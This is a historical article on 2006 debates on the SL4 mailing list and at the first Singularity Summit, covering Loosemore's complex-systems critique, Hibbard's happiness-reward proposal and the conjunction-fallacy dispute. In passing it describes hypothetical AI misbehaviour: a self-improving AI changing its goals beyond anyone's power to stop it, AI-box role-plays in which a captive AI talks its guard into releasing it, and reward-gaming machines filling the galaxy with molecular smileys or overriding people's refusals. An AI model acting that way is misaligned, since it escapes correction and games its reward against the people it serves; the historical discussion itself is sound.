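# The SL4 mailing list in 2006: the Loosemore dispute, the first Singularity Summit and the move to blogs

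## The SL4 list and Richard Loosemore's first proposal there

SL4 was an email discussion list on which programmers, scientists and futurists argued about machines more intelligent than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in the early 2000s and controlled it. Much of the early discussion of the risks of advanced AI took place there. In 2006 Yudkowsky quarreled on the list with the cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore and banned him. Discussion also began to move to blogs that year. The two had already disagreed in 2005 about how to build an intelligent machine and how anyone could know it was safe.

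### The list and its owner

SL4 split off from Extropians, an older list whose members expected technology to remove most limits on human life. Yudkowsky had already tried a split in April 1999, when he launched a list for "Singularitarians". In *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he praised the Extropians as extremely intelligent but recorded a repeated complaint that they spent too little time on what to do now. The complaint behind SL4 was different. One early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people could not reason coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already knew, and wanted a place for those who could.

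The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale that Yudkowsky had devised. Space exploration is at level 2 and nanotechnology at level 3. Level 4 is the Singularity, the hypothesized creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change expected to follow. A person's level depends more on composure than on knowledge. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, explained that the scale was supposed to measure what no longer shocked you, and put New Agers at about minus 3 because pyramids could still impress them. The nanotechnology think tank Foresight Institute, in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance", and suggested that this was probably the one where lower levels seemed boring and higher ones flaky.

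Newcomers got little help on the list. The organizers of SL4 ran a chat room that they described as much less formal and, unlike the list, "sometimes newbie-friendly". In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, a notice for one of the scheduled chats, Yudkowsky warned that SL4 usually preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. As the list's owner, he could forbid a subject or expel a member, and he used both powers against Loosemore in August 2006.

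Contributors included Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher developing his own design, and Brian Atkins, who had helped found Yudkowsky's institute. Justin Corwin reported on his "AI-box" experiments, in which a person playing a captive AI tries to talk a human guard into letting it out. Wei Dai, a programmer who debated with Yudkowsky on the list, keeps a mirror of its archive, which preserves the messages from 2005 and 2006.

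Many of the arguments concerned the work of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky was a research fellow. Its central idea was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligent AI whose goals reliably benefit people. The worry behind it was that a machine able to improve itself might also change its goals, and that by the time anyone noticed, nobody would be able to stop it. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which Goertzel warmly endorsed, discussed the idea in more than 270 pages.

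### Intelligence as a complex system

Loosemore graduated from University College London and worked in physics, AI and cognitive science. He later taught mathematics, physics and cognitive neuroscience at Wells College in upstate New York. On SL4 he attacked the theory of intelligence that list members favored, which was based on Bayesian inference, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence.

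*The Relevance of Complex Systems* (Loosemore, 2005), a long message to Yudkowsky dated September 7, begins with systems made of many simple, nearly identical parts that exchange messages and adapt. Most of these systems behave chaotically, and some lock into a single state. The few that settle into orderly behavior are complex systems in the technical sense. The order belongs to the whole system, and nobody seems able to derive it from the parts' rules by analytic mathematics.

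His example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step depending on how many of their eight neighbors are on. This rule produces "gliders", which move across the grid, and "guns", which fire gliders at regular intervals. Loosemore maintained that no function could take in the rule and return a description of every such form, so somebody has to run the game to find out what it produces.

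He thought the designers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that can think about as many subjects as a person can, were ignoring this. In his view, they noticed that good thinking looks Bayesian from the outside and then built machines out of Bayesian parts, as if the whole had to behave like its parts. Such a machine might run well for a while on knowledge its programmers had carefully set up, then gradually stop working as it tried to learn for itself. Loosemore compared the designers to someone laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where any small patch looks fine even though the tiles can't fit the whole.

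Yudkowsky had bet that he could show how Bayesian methods, given infinite computing power, would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence that Loosemore named. He had in mind AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and that no physical computer could run. Loosemore replied that Ptolemy's followers could have made the same offer, since with enough epicycles (circles riding on circles) they could reproduce any planetary path, and they were still wrong about what moved the planets.

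That is a fair answer to an argument from infinite computing power, but it is less fair to Yudkowsky's whole position. In the same exchange, he compared Bayesian theory to a way of measuring aerodynamic lift, which an engineer can use to judge how well a wing performs but which leaves the design of the airplane open. The charge applies more to Michael Wilson, a programmer who was experimenting with AGI designs and defended the Singularity Institute's approach on the list. Two weeks later, Wilson (2005) wrote in *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* that any system compatible with the known approaches to proving Friendliness would have to be "Bayesian from the ground up".

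The Game of Life also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Loosemore drew from it. He was right that no general procedure can predict what an arbitrary starting pattern will eventually do, and mathematicians have proved this. But enthusiasts have designed particular patterns, including working computers, whose behavior they can predict step by step. Similarly, no method can predict the behavior of every possible program, but engineers do prove things about programs they wrote with a proof in mind. Loosemore's argument therefore leaves open whether somebody could design an AGI whose important behavior can be proved.

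Loosemore answered this in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), when he reposted his case the following August. He allowed that a machine's Bayesian core might be entirely predictable, but he expected trouble in the machinery around it, which has to form new concepts from experience and connect internal symbols to the things they stand for (AI researchers call this the grounding problem). Whenever people had put such adaptive parts into a system, he wrote, it had turned chaotic, dead or complex. He argued that a machine that was Bayesian both in its parts and as a whole would be a freak among complex systems, and that anyone who believed in one should build it and show it working.

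This argument relies on a track record, which can mislead if few of the designers were trying to make their systems predictable. Loosemore did not overstate the argument, at least in his postscript, where he denied that a full Bayesian AGI *must* be complex, claimed only "overwhelming indications" that it would be, and added that it would be extraordinarily interesting if he were wrong.

### The proposal of October 2005

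In October Loosemore went from criticizing to proposing a research program. Wilson's reply of October 24, *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* (Wilson, 2005), quotes the proposal at length. Loosemore wrote that proofs are for mathematicians, and that asking for a proof about an AGI's behavior was like asking for a proof that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf.

If designers cannot calculate which parts will produce a mind, they have to search, and Loosemore wanted a tool for searching quickly. He described a development environment in which someone without expert programming skills could build 100 different designs for a cognitive system, feed them all the same data, and compare their internal behavior within a week, then do the same with another 100 the next week. He also thought that people on the list exaggerated the difficulty of building a human-like AGI.

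In the version he published in 2007, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, Loosemore explained more clearly why human cognition should guide the search. He called the gap between parts and whole the "global-local disconnect", and argued that since the human mind is the only general intelligence known to work, designers should stay close to it and explore variations from there.

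Wilson objected that researchers had been trying out mixtures of interacting local mechanisms for at least two decades, and he named several, among them John Holland's classifier systems. Loosemore demanded one example of anyone systematically varying the local mechanisms of *complete* AGI systems in search of stability. That evening, in a second message titled *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, Wilson (2005) offered Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that modified itself while Lenat tried out hundreds of hand-made rules of thumb on it. Eurisko was not a complete AGI, and as Wilson pointed out, nobody had built one. Loosemore could therefore fairly call his approach untried, but no research could have met his standard.

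Wilson's objection to the hundred designs a week was stronger. He argued that people can invent and enter only so much detail in that time. Either each design would have a very simple specification, making the search too coarse to find anything as intricate as a mind, or the hundred designs would be nearly alike, and the search would move very slowly through an enormous space. The plan could work if intelligence came in ready-made modules that only needed the right connections, but then all the hard work would lie in making the modules. Loosemore's program needed an answer to this objection, but Wilson's messages quote none from him.

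### Proof or stable motives

Loosemore also proposed to study safety by experiment. He wanted to give each machine a motivational and emotional system separate from its list of current goals. Researchers would put small versions of these machines into simple virtual worlds, vary their motives, and watch whether they cooperated, how they responded to threats, and whether their motives stayed stable. The researchers might even monitor a machine's "thoughts" for early signs of breakdown.

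Wilson thought the experiments were reasonable in themselves but "ridiculously unsafe" as a route to Friendly AI. He argued that trial and error works when the experimenter survives the errors, and that in this case it would probably get everyone killed. Good behavior from small systems in toy worlds also might not carry over to a large system in the real world. He wanted formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, and he accepted that an AGI open to such proof would be more like ordinary software than like an organism. He added that a human-like mind was a bad place to start, citing the psychology of "heuristics and biases", which studies people's systematic errors to infer the mental shortcuts behind them. That field became the subject of Loosemore's quarrel with Yudkowsky the next summer.

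Wilson wanted to prove something narrower than Loosemore's smiley-faced tree implies. In his September message he said he had no hope of predicting in detail what an AGI would think or do. The proof had to show only that the AGI's targets, the outcomes that the system as a whole works toward, would never drift outside set bounds. Any amount of complexity could go on inside those bounds. He treated which targets people should choose as a separate question, and was quite skeptical of Yudkowsky's ideas about it.

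Wilson wrote that someone could quite possibly build an AGI without proof, by "emergence", with enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, but that the result would very likely be hostile to human goals. Despite the tone of their exchange, he and Loosemore both believed that an unproven AGI could work, and both regarded the brain as a complex system. Loosemore concluded that absolute guarantees were a waste of time and that designers should look for "other indications of Friendliness". Wilson concluded that people should first try very hard for a guarantee, and fall back on the best probabilistic methods only if that proved impossible.

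Neither side had produced many results. Loosemore told Wilson that the institute had no workable theory of Friendly AI, only "armchair speculation". Wilson admitted he had no such theory, but said that such theories come after years of work on precursors, as in physics. A month earlier, Wilson had said that proof looked possible for machines with unlimited computing power, and that he knew of nobody else working on whether a real computer could run such a design.

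Loosemore's alternative was still changing. In August, *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, 2005) had argued that an AI able to read its own blueprint could choose its own motives, and that the motives it ended with were "quite probably not determined" by those it started with. Atkins had objected that a machine built to want only paperclips would never override that goal, because it would not want to. Loosemore replied that he sometimes shouted at his son under stress, regretted it, and would gladly switch off his anger for good. He attributed this wish to self-knowledge alone, with no new motive behind it. The example does not quite work, since a father who regrets shouting presumably already cares about his son, and the paperclip machine has no equivalent motive. Loosemore believed that an AI choosing freely would lean toward compassion, because indifference risks the destruction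 of all sentient life. He called this a slight inclination, not a law of nature, which is a weak basis for safety when the first such machine might shut down all its rivals, as he also expected.

By February 2011, Loosemore was basing his case on the AGI's design. *Safety of human-like motivation systems* described an AGI with motives as stable as a human's but without the modules for selfishness and aggression. He wrote that a stray cosmic ray would be no more likely to turn it violent than to give a person a working third arm. The comparison covers accidental damage but not a machine that deliberately rewrites its own motives, which was the case he had focused on in 2005. It also assumes that designers can remove aggression cleanly, although Wilson had already called it an open question how far the brain divides into such modules.

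Loosemore's 2014 paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, explains the mechanism in more detail. He discusses a story in which an AI is told to make people happy and puts them all on dopamine drips despite their protests. He argues that a machine so sure of its own faulty reasoning would make too many mistakes to become superintelligent. He proposes replacing the single explicit goal with a very large number of weak constraints that act together, so that no single bad inference can determine what the machine does.

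## The May 2006 Singularity Summit and Bill Hibbard's objections

In the spring of 2006 the Singularity Institute presented its ideas to a far larger audience than SL4's. On April 13 Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded a press release to the list under the title *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* and told members to reserve places quickly. The Singularity Summit would be a free one-day event at Stanford Memorial Auditorium on Saturday, May 13. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which studies the relationship between people and computers, hosted it. The co-sponsors were the Singularity Institute, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, the investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, the design studio MINE and a student transhumanist group.

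Accounts differ on whose event it was. After the longevity blog Fight Aging! called the Singularity Institute the principal driving force, Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, responded. In Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, he concedes that the description was partly accurate but calls the Summit a Stanford event that the Symbolic Systems Program organized and the institute co-sponsored. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a later page about the annual conference it became, names MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel as founders. These accounts can both be right, since a university can host an event that somebody else started. Kurzweil's publicist credited Emerson with leading the effort with Kurzweil.

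The organizers announced a question for each of nine speakers:

| Speaker | Question |
|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Will superintelligence help reduce existential risks, such as war or terrorism with advanced nanotechnology? |
| Cory Doctorow, novelist | Will our technology serve us or control us? |
| K. Eric Drexler, nanotechnology pioneer | Will nanoscale production systems help to build more complex ones, in a loop that speeds up change? |
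| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | How likely is a network of superminds to eclipse or absorb us within a few decades? |
| Ray Kurzweil, keynote speaker | Will the Singularity come gradually or rapidly, and how will humans stay in control? |
| Max More, futurist | Will our emotional and ethical intelligence keep up with our cognitive abilities? |
| Christine Peterson, nanotechnology pioneer | How can we bring humanity and the biosphere safely through the Singularity? |
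| Sebastian Thrun, director of Stanford's AI laboratory | How does AI compare with human skills, given the recent race between driverless cars? |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | How can we shape the intelligence explosion for the benefit of humanity? |

The environmental writer Bill McKibben, a critic of the whole project, would appear from Maine on a life-size 3D display.

### Predictions, regulation and the list members

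In the comments under the Fight Aging! post, a reader named Kip Werking asked why the institute's supporters worked so hard to bring about something they feared. Werking quoted the institute's website, which gave its mission as accelerating the arrival of the Singularity. Emerson replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He said the real aim was to find out whether Friendly AI was viable and, if research showed it was, to create it. He was not confident that the outcome would be good.

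On May 3, ten days before the Summit, Bob Seidensticker asked Yudkowsky on SL4 whether they should warn people about irresponsible predictions. Yudkowsky answered that popular futurism was so broken that he couldn't fix it unless he spent his whole life on it. He thought it would be easier to build an AI than to get people to stop predicting when AI would arrive.

Seidensticker also asked about Kurzweil. Yudkowsky called him a serious, honest futurist whose book *The Singularity Is Near* contained "far, far too many details to be true". He suspected Kurzweil of the conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" more probable than "A" alone. For example, somebody is more likely to create AI by any method than to create it by reverse-engineering the human brain. Each detail Kurzweil added therefore made the whole story less probable, even if it made the story more convincing.

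Yudkowsky himself noticed that one could say the same of a detailed physics textbook. For the criticism to hold, he needed to show that a particular detail was wrong, and he did not argue that any was. He also thought Kurzweil's broad predictions were probable. His message included a section on the fallacy from a book chapter he was writing, and Loosemore's reply to that section began their quarrel.

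A week later Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006) that none of the Summit's speakers was likely to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. Kurzweil had written that a greater intelligence would always get around the safeguards of a lesser one. McKibben wanted to ban the new technologies completely, which Hibbard thought shameful and politically impossible. In Hibbard's view, Yudkowsky had only contempt for regulation, and his institute seemed to intend to build the first AI and have it take over the world before governments could react. Hibbard hoped that Bostrom would speak up, and suggested the bioethicist James Hughes and the Dalai Lama as further speakers. He wanted treaties on intelligent weapons and a broad public movement for regulation, like those for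 consumer safety and the environment.

The complaint seems not to have been sent to SL4. Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, replied within the hour, and his subject line had the tags of three other lists: AGI, extropy-chat and the World Transhumanist Association's wta-talk. He strongly agreed that regulation had received too little attention. He argued that moderate rules against hostile or runaway AI would help prevent calls for a complete ban.

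Jeff Medina suggested that Hibbard send questions to the Summit, and Hibbard did so the same day. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anybody else and take over the world and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design except through government. The question was hard for the institute because knowing how to build a safe AI does not stop somebody else from building an unsafe one. Emerson had partly answered it in April by saying that the institute would create Friendly AI itself if it could. In *two questions for Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2006) also suggested a technical remedy, an AI that valued human happiness above its own freedom and so would have no motive to get around safeguards.

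Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued about regulation before. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accused the institute of overlooking the political process and quoted Yudkowsky's prediction in *Creating Friendly AI* that any rules Congress enforced would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky challenged him to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity, and said that no advocate had ever done so. Hibbard did not name one. He replied that his case was based on the probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and that he did not have all the answers about how to regulate. In 2006, however, he was asking only for someone to argue for regulation on stage, which does not require a draft law.

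### What the speakers said

Kurzweil's publicist reported that more than 1,800 seats were filled and another 1,000 people were on the waiting list. According to the blog posts collected in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*, Kurzweil predicted a $1,000 computer with the power of a human brain by 2020 and, by the late 2020s, artificial blood cells that would let people sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for an hour. He also expected that within 15 years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year, which did not happen.

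Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, spoke second. He used his own cartoons against Kurzweil's forecast that people would upload their minds to computers, as steve.blog's *short attention span theater* (2006) recounts. Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot* describes him as skeptical of the short timescales and of immortality, but concerned that mainstream scientists were neither taking the core ideas seriously nor finding serious arguments against them. An audience member, writing in Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?*, thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion, and could not yet see much science in the ideas. Thrun, whose team's driverless car had won the 2005 race, mostly described the car and said little about the Singularity.

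Bostrom talked mainly about existential risks, those that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. According to IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible sudden disasters. He thought such a disaster was easier to imagine if AI improved very rapidly, but still a threat if it improved more slowly. He put existential risk at 25%, and cited the astronomer Martin Rees's figure of 50% for the next hundred years. He admitted that such numbers were to some extent "grabbed from a hat", and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it.

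He also thought people were bad at reasoning about scale. In one experiment, participants would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from uncovered oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He said nobody really knew what to do about existential risk. His suggestions included more research, new institutions and work on Friendly AI. Hibbard had hoped he would call for regulation of AI, but he did not.

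Yudkowsky's talk was called "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion". According to a brief outline in Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), he began with the concept of intelligence and discussed an AI with access to its own source code, which could produce one improved version of itself after another.

McKibben told the audience that people should aim to live rather than to live forever. One live blogger called this a remarkably shallow platitude. Another complained that, even in Silicon Valley, the loudest applause went to the speakers with the most "reactionary" views.

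### A galaxy of smiling faces

On June 4, in *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) sent SL4 and several other lists two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing, and asked readers to report gross mistakes. One chapter covered heuristics and biases. The other, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, was meant to be the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and used one of Hibbard's proposals as an example of what not to do.

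Hibbard had published the proposal in 2001. He wanted to give machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans, instead of laws to obey. Programmers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into much more intelligent ones, so that human happiness rewarded the machines' behavior and unhappiness discouraged it. AI researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning.

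Yudkowsky compared the plan to a story about the US Army, in which a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) was trained on photographs to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days instead. He suggested that a superintelligence that valued smiles might similarly fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Neither man gave a source for the tank story in the exchange that followed, so it illustrates the problem but is not evidence that the problem ever occurred.

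Hibbard objected the next day that he had never proposed using neural networks like the Army's, and that Yudkowsky was explaining the failure of somebody else's idea. Yudkowsky replied that the network illustrated a general problem with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labeled. He added that anyone can promise that some other algorithm will avoid the problem, but that Hibbard had not produced one or warned his readers of the danger.

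Hibbard also thought the smiley faces were absurd. He argued that by the time anybody could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recognizer of human emotion that was better than any person, and tiny pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky answered that the machine is its code, so there is no separate machine to inspect the code and reject it if it does the wrong thing. In his view, the machine cannot make molecular smileys early on, so its trainers never get to mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, the trainers' frowns count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles.

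On June 12 Yudkowsky explained the point more carefully. Any program can tell a smiley from a human smile, since the two pictures contain different pixels, but it may still put them in the same category. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, labeled good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labeled bad. The rules "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit all fifteen examples. The trainers may not discover which rule the machine has learned until it classifies a smiley. Extra computing power does not help, because the pictures don't show which rule the trainers had in mind.

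Hibbard replied on June 15 that people agree about categories well enough to understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to agree with them too if it were rewarded for agreeing, and that people agree a molecular smiley is not a human. He also called Yudkowsky's scenario inconsistent because it required a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley from a person.

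The charge of inconsistency is weak, because a machine could understand exactly what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else.

Hibbard's appeal to agreement is stronger. It comes from a newer design he published in 2004. One set of learning processes keeps relearning who is human and who is happy, with people's agreement as its reward. Another set learns how to behave, with human happiness as its reward. This gives people a chance to correct mistakes that the 2001 design would have made permanent. But Yudkowsky pointed out that such a machine might count tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. The design is also circular, since the machine learns what a human is from those it already recognizes as human.

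Yudkowsky argued that the proposal would destroy the world if it worked, but his example shows only that good results in training do not guarantee good results later. It does not show how often they will fail to carry over. On June 7 Hibbard had asked him either to prove that reinforcement learning must fail or to attack a stronger version of it, for which Hibbard listed six conditions. For example, the machine would learn what makes each person happy in the long term, and would count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic* and said he might not have time to discuss the technical disagreement at length.

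Robin Lee Powell did discuss it on SL4. He thought the six conditions failed at once, because the machine could find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on, much like the dopamine-drip AI in the story Loosemore later analyzed. Hibbard answered that the machine would aim at long-term life satisfaction, which people recognize in those who are active, have love in their lives and do meaningful work. He asked why the machine, which would understand this as well as Powell did, would do something people clearly did not want. Powell replied that a person cares about what others say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would care only about what made them happy. Hibbard said that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions. Even so, his machine would treat a refusal only as evidence about happiness, and might override it if it expected people to be happier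 afterward.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned a different part of the chapter. In *Two draft papers*, posted to extropy-chat, Hanson (2006) asked why a single, fairly isolated AI would suddenly go from negligible to overwhelmingly powerful. He argued that knowledge grows in the largest system whose members can easily share it. People share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with others, yet most innovation comes from ideas that pass between people. An AI's improvements would normally spread to other AIs and to humans, unless the AI had an enormous advantage in sharing them internally.

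Much of Yudkowsky's case against Hibbard depends on this question. If AI improves gradually and in many places, trainers may catch a machine favoring smileys while they can still correct it, and governments may have time to pass the laws Hibbard wanted.

Hibbard's remaining objection was that it was unfair to criticize hard-wired recognition, which he had dropped in favor of the 2004 design. He wanted Yudkowsky to criticize that design instead. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two and thought the later text was much less clear to outside readers. He explained that the book's editors had asked him to quote specific people. Most of those he disagreed with had made their arguments in conversation or quick emails, but Hibbard had published his in a journal.

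Yudkowsky said he could not justly stop anyone from quoting *Creating Friendly AI* as a mistake, but he would be "rightly offended" if they implied that he still held its views. By that standard he owed Hibbard a correction, and in his first reply he promised a footnote linking to Hibbard's rebuttal, whatever else happened in the conversation. By June 12 he also planned to cite the 2004 paper in the footnote and say that the proposal now had two layers, but he meant to keep the 2001 quotation. Hibbard posted their emails online as his rebuttal and thanked him for the footnote, but said he would still be dissatisfied if the chapter relied on a machine that could rule the world but could not tell a smiley face from a human.

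## The argument over the conjunction fallacy

The draft passage that Yudkowsky posted on the morning of May 3 began by describing an invented woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined antinuclear demonstrations. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Yudkowsky reported that 85% chose the second. That answer breaks the rule that p(A and B) ≤ p(A). The mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and Yudkowsky suspected Kurzweil of making it.

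Loosemore replied about two hours later with *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (Loosemore, 2006), in which he argued that the students had sensibly answered a different question. In ordinary conversation, people fill in what a questioner leaves out. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" will quite likely take the shorter option to mean a bank teller who is *not* active in the movement. Loosemore thought that anyone who wanted the strict logical meaning would add that the teller might or might not be active.

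Whether the usual answer is wrong depends on what the students took "bank teller" to mean. Suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description, that 20 of them are bank tellers, and that 15 of those 20 are active feminists. The probability that Linda is a feminist bank teller is then 0.015, and the probability that she is a bank teller is 0.020, so the usual answer is wrong. But if "bank teller" means a teller who is not a feminist, it covers only five women, and its probability is 0.005. The usual answer is then right, because Linda is three times as likely to be a feminist bank teller.

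Loosemore also claimed that the mental processes behind such answers are powerful machinery, not flaws, and that Yudkowsky's criticism of Kurzweil was therefore misguided. Those claims need different evidence, and they could be true even if he was wrong about how the students understood the question.

### Did the students hear "not a feminist"?

Tversky and Kahneman had considered the same reading 23 years earlier. The paper that Yudkowsky's draft cited was *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). In it they suggest that the literal question may have seemed too trivial to take seriously, so that students heard "bank teller and not a feminist" instead. To find out, they asked a new group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which makes sense even when one statement includes the other. They also tried several other versions:

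| Task | Participants | Share favoring "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement separately | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement separately | 64 graduate students who had taken statistics | 36% |

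The "whether or not" version is very close to the wording Loosemore recommended, and most students still gave the wrong answer. The fall from 82% to 57% suggests that wording affected some of them. But Tversky and Kahneman found that the new phrase also made the statement seem to fit Linda better, just by mentioning feminism. When separate groups rated the statements, plain "bank teller" averaged 3.3 and "bank teller whether or not" averaged 3.9, although the two mean the same thing.

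The best evidence against Loosemore's reading comes from students who never saw the two options together. They ranked a list that contained either "bank teller" or "feminist bank teller", but not both, so they had no contrast from which to infer "not a feminist". Ranked against the same five other statements, with 1 as the most probable, "feminist bank teller" averaged 3.3 and "bank teller" averaged 4.4. Students who saw both statements produced the same averages.

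Tversky and Kahneman also asked some of their participants how they had understood the question. They gave 103 physicians short case histories and asked them to rank symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such cases, but most of the physicians ranked shortness of breath and partial paralysis together as more probable than partial paralysis alone. Across five such problems, an average of 91% broke the conjunction rule. Afterward, 60 of the 62 physicians who answered a question about their interpretation said they had taken each symptom to be one of the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

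Yudkowsky was therefore right to call Loosemore's suggestion an "old, old, old alternative hypothesis" that experiments had disconfirmed. But he did not describe any of those experiments, although he could have given the result from the 119 students in one sentence. Instead, he told Loosemore to read the literature, starting with two books.

### Earthquakes and dice

Loosemore saw that his reading could not explain another experiment in Yudkowsky's message. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked each student one of two questions. Some estimated the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Others estimated the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood that year. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake.

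Loosemore suggested that the first group never thought of earthquakes, tried to recall ordinary floods that had killed so many people, couldn't, and gave a low number. The second group, he thought, took it for granted that an earthquake could cause a flood, and mostly estimated the chance of a deadly earthquake. He added that this explanation would need testing, and that somebody might already have done the experiment. Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was similar: the question reminded people of a way such a flood could happen. They reserved the word "fallacy" for people who compare the two statements directly, and called results like this one "conjunction errors". Loosemore gave a good account of how the students went wrong, but it doesn't make their answers right, because anyone who forgets about earthquakes will underestimate the danger of floods.

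The dice bet was harder for Loosemore to explain. An experimenter rolls a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. Each student picks one of three sequences, RGRRR, GRGRRR or GRRRRR, and wins $25 if it comes up on successive rolls. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% picked GRGRRR. But GRGRRR contains RGRRR, so it can't win unless RGRRR wins too. Starting from any particular roll, the chance of RGRRR is 2/3 × (1/3)⁴, or about 0.0082. The extra green at the front multiplies this by two-thirds, giving about 0.0055. The question does not use the word "probable", and students had no reason to think that RGRRR would stop winning if a green came before it.

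Loosemore did not discuss this bet in his message of May 3. He tried it later, when he had forgotten the answer, and picked GRGRRR. He explained that he had been rushing and had compared the proportions of green and red without noticing that the first sequence was shorter. "I am stupid and irrational, apparently!" he wrote, with heavy sarcasm.

On August 25 Yudkowsky quoted this account and replied that it was the standard result, with its standard interpretation. Loosemore had used representativeness, the shortcut of judging how probable something is by how typical it looks. Most of the die's faces are green, and GRGRRR has a larger share of greens than the other two sequences. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 50 people to rank the sequences by how well they represented the die, 88% put GRGRRR first and GRRRRR last. Yudkowsky was right, and Loosemore's honest report of his reasoning describes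 the shortcut well.

In his August message, Yudkowsky quoted Loosemore's account and his own "old, old, old" reply without dates. Loosemore's mention of "all the Conjunction Fallacy stuff in the last week" suggests that he tried the bet in May, soon after the draft appeared, although he could also have written this if the argument had resumed in August. Loosemore stood by his original case, and on August 26 he reposted the text of his May 3 reply under the title "What Happens When Humans are Not Perfectly Rational?"

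Yudkowsky, however, revised his chapter. His May message had included the dice bet, which he had already cut from the chapter, and a claim that 76% of the subjects, when shown the argument for RGRRR, "agreed and switched choices". This claim was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman had shown two arguments to 88 new students, who had not placed a bet and so had no choices to switch, and 76% picked the valid argument as correct. In the draft of August 31, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he put the bet back without this claim. He now mentioned the "not active" reading, without naming Loosemore, and used the bet to rule it out. He added that the conjunction fallacy had "survived all experimental tests meant to disprove it".

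### Other ways to misread the question

That was too strong, because psychologists had found other misreadings that explained more than Loosemore's did. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) focuses on the word "probable", which in everyday speech can also mean plausible or credible. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant. Students don't need Linda's life story to work out that bank tellers outnumber feminist bank tellers, so after reading it they conclude that the experimenter wants to know which description suits her.

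The researchers gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 made the usual choice. The students then had to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who did not know the German word. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility".

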